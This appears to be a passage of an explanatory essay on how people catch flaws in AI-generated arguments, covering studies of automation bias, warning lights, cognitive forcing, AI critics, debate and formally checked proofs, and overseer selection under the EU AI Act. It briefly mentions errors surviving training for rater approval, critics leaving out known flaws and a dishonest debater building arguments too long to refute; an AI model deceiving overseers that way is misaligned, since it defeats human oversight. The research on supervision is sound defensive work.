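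The majority result suggests that many readers followed the apparent logic of the text to the same wrong conclusion about how the model had used it. If they had mostly understood the text and made scattered, careless mistakes, a majority vote should have cancelled many of them out. More ability might not prevent the shared error, and a very logical reader could even be more confident in the wrong account. Levy and colleagues' overall figures don't show whether ability helps.

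A reader can judge whether a written argument is sound without being able to tell whether the model used it to reach its answer. Suppose a model writes that a shop sells 12 boxes of 15 pens, that 12 × 15 is 170, and that the shop therefore sells 180 pens. A reader can see that the multiplication is wrong without knowing how the model works. But she can't infer that the model used the 170 to get its answer, which is correct. If she corrects the faulty step and then trusts whatever depends on it, she may be relying on a connection that appears in the text but played no part in how the model got its answer.

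### Which reader catches which flaw?

The table shows who seems most likely to catch each kind of flaw without help. "Data" means at least one study compared readers on that kind of flaw or a closely related one. "Inference" means the entry is based on how the flaw works, not on a direct comparison of readers.

| Flaw | Reader most likely to catch it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Someone who knows the relevant fact and recalls it while reading | **Data:** pupils who had solved a maths question themselves judged a robot's answer to it much better than those who hadn't |
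| Unsupported step in a specialist argument | Someone trained in that kind of argument | **Data:** mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed proof, and first-year students about half |
| Invalid step in a short argument about a familiar topic | A reflective reader, especially if she finds the conclusion hard to believe | **Data:** Trippas and colleagues' reanalysis, using arguments that people wrote |
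| Tempting wrong answer to a puzzle | Someone with high fluid intelligence | **Data:** Shaw and Nave, although some participants may have solved the puzzle without checking the chatbot's argument |
| Contradiction within the text | Someone with good working memory and reading comprehension | **Data, but exploratory:** Flores Cruz's dissertation. Friedman and colleagues didn't compare readers by ability |
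| Right answer with a wrong explanation | Someone who knows why the answer is right | **Inference:** pupils who had the right answer objected to such replies less often than pupils who didn't |
| Decisive omission | Someone who knows many cases and counterexamples from the field | **Inference** |
| Invented source | Someone who knows the literature, or anyone who tries to find the source | **Inference** |
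| Error left after training for approval | Someone with more time than the raters had, or with different ways of checking | **Inference:** Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators by ability |

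## What helps people notice, even when the machine knows more than they do?

An organisation can change what its staff see, what they learn and when they have to decide, though it can't do much about how intelligent they are. Shaw and Nave's participants, for instance, overrode about twice as many of a chatbot's wrong answers when they got money and feedback. Most such measures aim to make people accept fewer wrong answers, but people who also reject more right answers haven't become better judges.

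### A traffic light for physicians

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to help physicians decide which of a chatbot's recommendations to doubt. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

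The lights were based on confidence ratings from other language models. According to the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the physicians became more selective. If they had merely become more suspicious, they would probably have lost points on the three sound recommendations. If they had lost 5 points there, they would have needed to gain about 20 on the flawed ones to reach the same average. That isn't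 impossible, since physicians who diagnose well on their own can ignore a chatbot and still score well.

Even if the physicians did become more selective, the lights may be the reason. A red light marks where to look, so a physician can reject a faulty recommendation without having noticed a problem herself. This is still useful, but it depends on the models detecting the error. The researchers planted these errors, but when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one and produce a green light, which gives the physician less reason to look.

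### What a lesson can change

In *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, Li, Liu and colleagues gave high-school students on a summer course a two-and-a-half-hour lesson about hallucinations, the false information that language models make up. The 19 students in the study did two short tasks before the lesson and two similar ones after it. One task was to answer questions about events too recent for the chatbots provided, and the other was to find ten links supporting one side of a debate. Chatbots often invent such links.

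All 19 students agreed beforehand that language models can be wrong, but this didn't make them check consistently. Eleven took some precaution on the current-events task, such as searching the web, and ten made sure that all their links worked. Only four did both. If precautions on one task were unrelated to precautions on the other, about six students would have done both, so there is no sign in this small group that some students are careful about everything.

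In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people checked either every answer or none. But all six questions were of the same sort. People may form separate checking habits for different tasks, in which case someone who always verifies a statistic might never open a citation.

Before the lesson, one student mentioned that a model's training data stops at some date; afterwards, 16 did. Many more students also took precautions on the current-events task, but they handled citations much as before. Perhaps this is because citations take more work to check: students had to check ten links separately, but could settle a question about a concert with one search.

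The lesson evidently got students to look things up in one of the two tasks. It is harder to say whether they became better judges, because the researchers counted any use of a search engine as a precaution, whether or not the student had noticed anything wrong. The study also had no comparison group, so some students may have improved because they were doing the task a second time.

Other lessons teach reasoning itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a language-model tutor that teaches people about logical fallacies by questioning them, and it outperformed language models without its teaching methods. That is encouraging, but learners would also have to recognise a fallacy weeks later, in an answer they had asked for and wanted to use. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that conversations with an AI system lowered people's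 belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognising it.

### Shorter answers and constant warnings

After finding that statistics learners reported few of the errors planted in a chatbot's replies, Li and colleagues tried changing the chatbot. One version gave less wordy replies, and learners detected more of the errors that involved logical fallacies. They didn't consult other resources any more than before, so the change seems to have made the flaws easier to see in the text itself. A shorter reply leaves fewer statements to compare. However, brevity doesn't always help, since Friedman and colleagues' participants did worst on short answers.

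Another version of the chatbot always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A warning on every reply does not show which replies are wrong. It can prompt people to check, or it can make them use the chatbot less. Li and colleagues concluded that designers need to make such signals more credible and keep learners engaged when they turn away from the chatbot.

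*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment that measured selectivity directly. About 400 American crowdworkers answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test, and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans two jars contained. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. The researchers changed the advice for three of the four groups by adding a reminder to verify it, highlighting words the model had assigned a low probability, or giving an argument for an answer without stating the answer.

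The researchers compared how often people followed good and bad advice when it conflicted with their first answer. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to follow. Suppose a warning lowers the share of wrong advice that people follow from 60% to 45%, but also lowers the share of right advice they follow from 80% to 60%. Out of 100 pieces of each, they will follow 15 fewer wrong ones and 20 fewer right ones.

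### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system suggested the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The table shows which ingredients people chose when the AI was wrong. The two figures for each group don't add up to 100% because people could also make a mistake different from the AI's.

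| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% |
| Everyone: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| High need for cognition: followed the wrong suggestion | 77% | 57% |
| High need for cognition: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the wrong suggestion | 50% | 37% |
| Low need for cognition: chose the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |

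People who worked without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when they used the AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so requiring people to decide first had no clear advantage over requiring them to wait.

Accuracy across all the questions was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). People did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without, so forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. It also seems to have made them more willing to reject both.

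Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that people with a high need for cognition benefited most. The table supports this only weakly, since they gained 21 points in choosing the right ingredient and the others gained 17. The gap was wider for the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement, with the first group rising from 2% to 11% and the others from 3% to 6%. But the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and a significant gain in one group but not the other doesn't show that the gains differed.

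When suggestions appeared immediately, people who enjoy thinking followed wrong ones more often than others did. The others were just as bad at finding the right ingredient and made more mistakes of their own, so the difference wasn't because they had noticed more errors.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a related result from two experiments, on finding shortest paths and correcting spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none, and least when they saw a full one. In tasks like these, a person can check an explanation by looking at it, so a partial explanation may leave out the part that would reveal the error.

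Deciding before seeing the advice makes a physician harder to mislead, but it can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

Asking people a question about the argument may work better than making them wait. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a piece of writing before they reviewed its draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

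The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental load. Combining it with the "what if" question may have been useless or even harmful. Participants considered the "what if" question more helpful, so their preferences would have been a bad guide to choosing a design. Their thinking dispositions and familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgement, but over-reliance depended mainly on the design. Inglis and Alcock believe mathematicians also look for hidden assumptions when they read a proof. A prompt might get a beginner to look for them too, though she would still need to know whether they are true.

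### When the machine is usually right

In the cases so far, a careful reader could often have worked out the answer herself. But many readers now use models that know far more about the subject than they do, so their own answers are of little use for checking the model's arguments.

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing would give 25%. Rein and colleagues made the test partly to help researchers study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

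At the time, GPT-4 got 39%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra got 96% on GPQA's Diamond subset. Rein and colleagues selected the subset's 198 questions largely because specialists had answered them correctly and most outsiders hadn't. The 96% is OpenAI's own figure, and some of the remaining 4% may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

Suppose an outsider who is right 34% of the time checks a model that is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 66 questions out of 100, and the outsider will be right on only one of them. A specialist who is right 65% of the time will disagree with the model on about 37 questions and be right on two or three. Comparing the machine's answers with their own worked for the primary pupils and their robot, but with a model this accurate, almost every disagreement is a false alarm, even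 for specialists.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, where g is the difference in standard deviations). They would often have done better by leaving the task to the AI.

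When people alone outperformed the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one experiment on recognising birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

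People who are good at a task probably also know better when to trust their own answers. But the experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most required a choice between fixed options. A person reading an argument can examine its steps as well as compare its conclusion with her own. To benefit from this when she couldn't have produced the argument herself, she needs help that makes a flaw easier to recognise than to find.

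### Pointing at the suspect step

Most people wouldn't find the mistake in the flawed proof about primes on their own, but they could understand it if someone pointed to the third line and offered 9 as a counterexample. An AI critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's output, is meant to provide this kind of help, so that the reader has to judge an objection instead of searching for one.

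Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did.

That critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead the people reading its comments. Human reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. So the people still helped, mainly by rejecting bad objections.

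False objections become a serious problem when flaws are rare. If 5% of arguments are flawed, and a critic objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones, only 14% of the arguments it objects to are flawed. A reader who learns that objections are usually wrong may start to ignore them.

A critic may also find the fatal flaw but not make it stand out, as happened with the automated reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Saunders and colleagues found that even large models may leave relevant knowledge about a flaw out of their critiques, so a critique that mentions no flaw is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

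### Letting two models argue

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed people answering questions with ChatGPT and found that they took contradictions within an explanation as a sign of unreliability. Debate is set up to produce contradictions. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. If one debater uses a false premise or leaves out a decisive fact, the other is supposed to point it out.

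Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people as the debaters. The judges had to answer difficult questions about stories they couldn't read, while the debaters had the full text and could show the judges quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. When they questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time.

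In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with a 48% baseline. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because an answer that the text supports is easier to argue for well.

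A judge in a debate has to choose one of two answers, so she can't improve by becoming more suspicious of both debaters. Gains from debate are therefore better evidence that people have improved at telling right answers from wrong ones than a fall in the number of wrong answers they accept is.

However, these judges lacked information rather than skill. Checking whether a quotation supports a claim about a story takes only ordinary reading ability. On a GPQA question, a judge might have every relevant fact and still be unable to tell which debater is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for either side. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters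 had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and science.

A deeper problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, is that a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that her honest opponent knows it must be wrong somewhere but can't say where. The judge therefore can't infer that an argument is sound just because the opponent can't point to a faulty step.

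Prior belief also affects how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between two AI systems or the advice of one. Debate improved accuracy by about 15 points among people with mainstream views and by about 5 among sceptics. It therefore helped less for the people most likely to be wrong, but neither group ended up worse off.

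### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can have a computer check every step. She or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each line follows from earlier lines and accepted axioms. Nobody can call a step trivial and skip it. Someone who can't follow the proof can still rely on it, whether its author was a person, an honest model or a model trained to sound convincing.

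The reader still has to check that the formal theorem means what its author claims in ordinary language. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 5 − 7 is 0 and 5 − 7 + 7 is 7. A statement can look right to a mathematician but mean something else, and the program will correctly confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Someone also has to check that the proof uses no extra axioms. These checks take much less work than following a long proof, but they require knowing the definitions, so an outsider can't do them alone.

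On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 15 years. When a result has a formal proof in Lean, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the theorem is stated as intended and whether it matters. They have to read the other arguments line by line, and any mistakes may be of a kind they haven't seen before.

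Few other subjects can be checked this way. A program can't confirm that a contract is fair or that a patient has pneumonia, because there are no axioms from which the answer follows. A formal checker could at most confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated premises, and the reader would still have to find any false premises.

### Choosing the people who check

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

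These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

Article 14 mostly covers what the system must allow an overseer to do. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". An employer could take that to mean a degree and ten years in the job, but it could also test whether candidates catch errors.

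The evidence gives limited support to relying on credentials. Knowing the subject helps a great deal in noticing false premises, so it makes sense to require a qualification in the field. Recent training in the exact task may matter even more. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that training level had a very strong protective effect among 20 radiology residents (odds ratio 0.09), but they want larger studies to confirm it. In the larger studies by Yu and Gaube and their colleagues, years of experience did not predict who benefited from AI or who got both cases with bad advice wrong. Asking candidates how good they are at spotting errors is no more useful than counting their years of experience.

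Testing overseers is more promising, partly because measured skill predicted how accurate Yu's radiologists were with AI. But Yu and colleagues measured skill at reading X-rays, not at catching a machine's mistakes. A study could choose one group of overseers by credentials and another by a detection test, then count how many errors each group caught at work. Without that comparison, the case for testing depends on the alternatives being weak.

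A short test can also mislead. Someone who catches 70% of flaws in the long run could easily catch from 10 to 18 in a test with 20 flawed arguments. An employer could use a test of that size to exclude very poor checkers, but not to rank the good ones. The test would also need sound arguments, so that candidates couldn't pass by objecting to everything. It should resemble the job, because students who checked facts didn't reliably check citations. The employer would have to replace the test's examples as models began to make different mistakes.

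Organisations could keep testing people after they start the job. Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Planted errors make flaws less rare and give people feedback on the ones they miss, which ordinary work seldom does. In a 2007 study of visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. The practice mainly changed how readily people reported a target, but that is a large part of the problem when almost everything a checker sees is sound. An organisation that did this with a chatbot's arguments would have to record every error it planted and, before anyone acted on the arguments, remove the errors that nobody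 caught.
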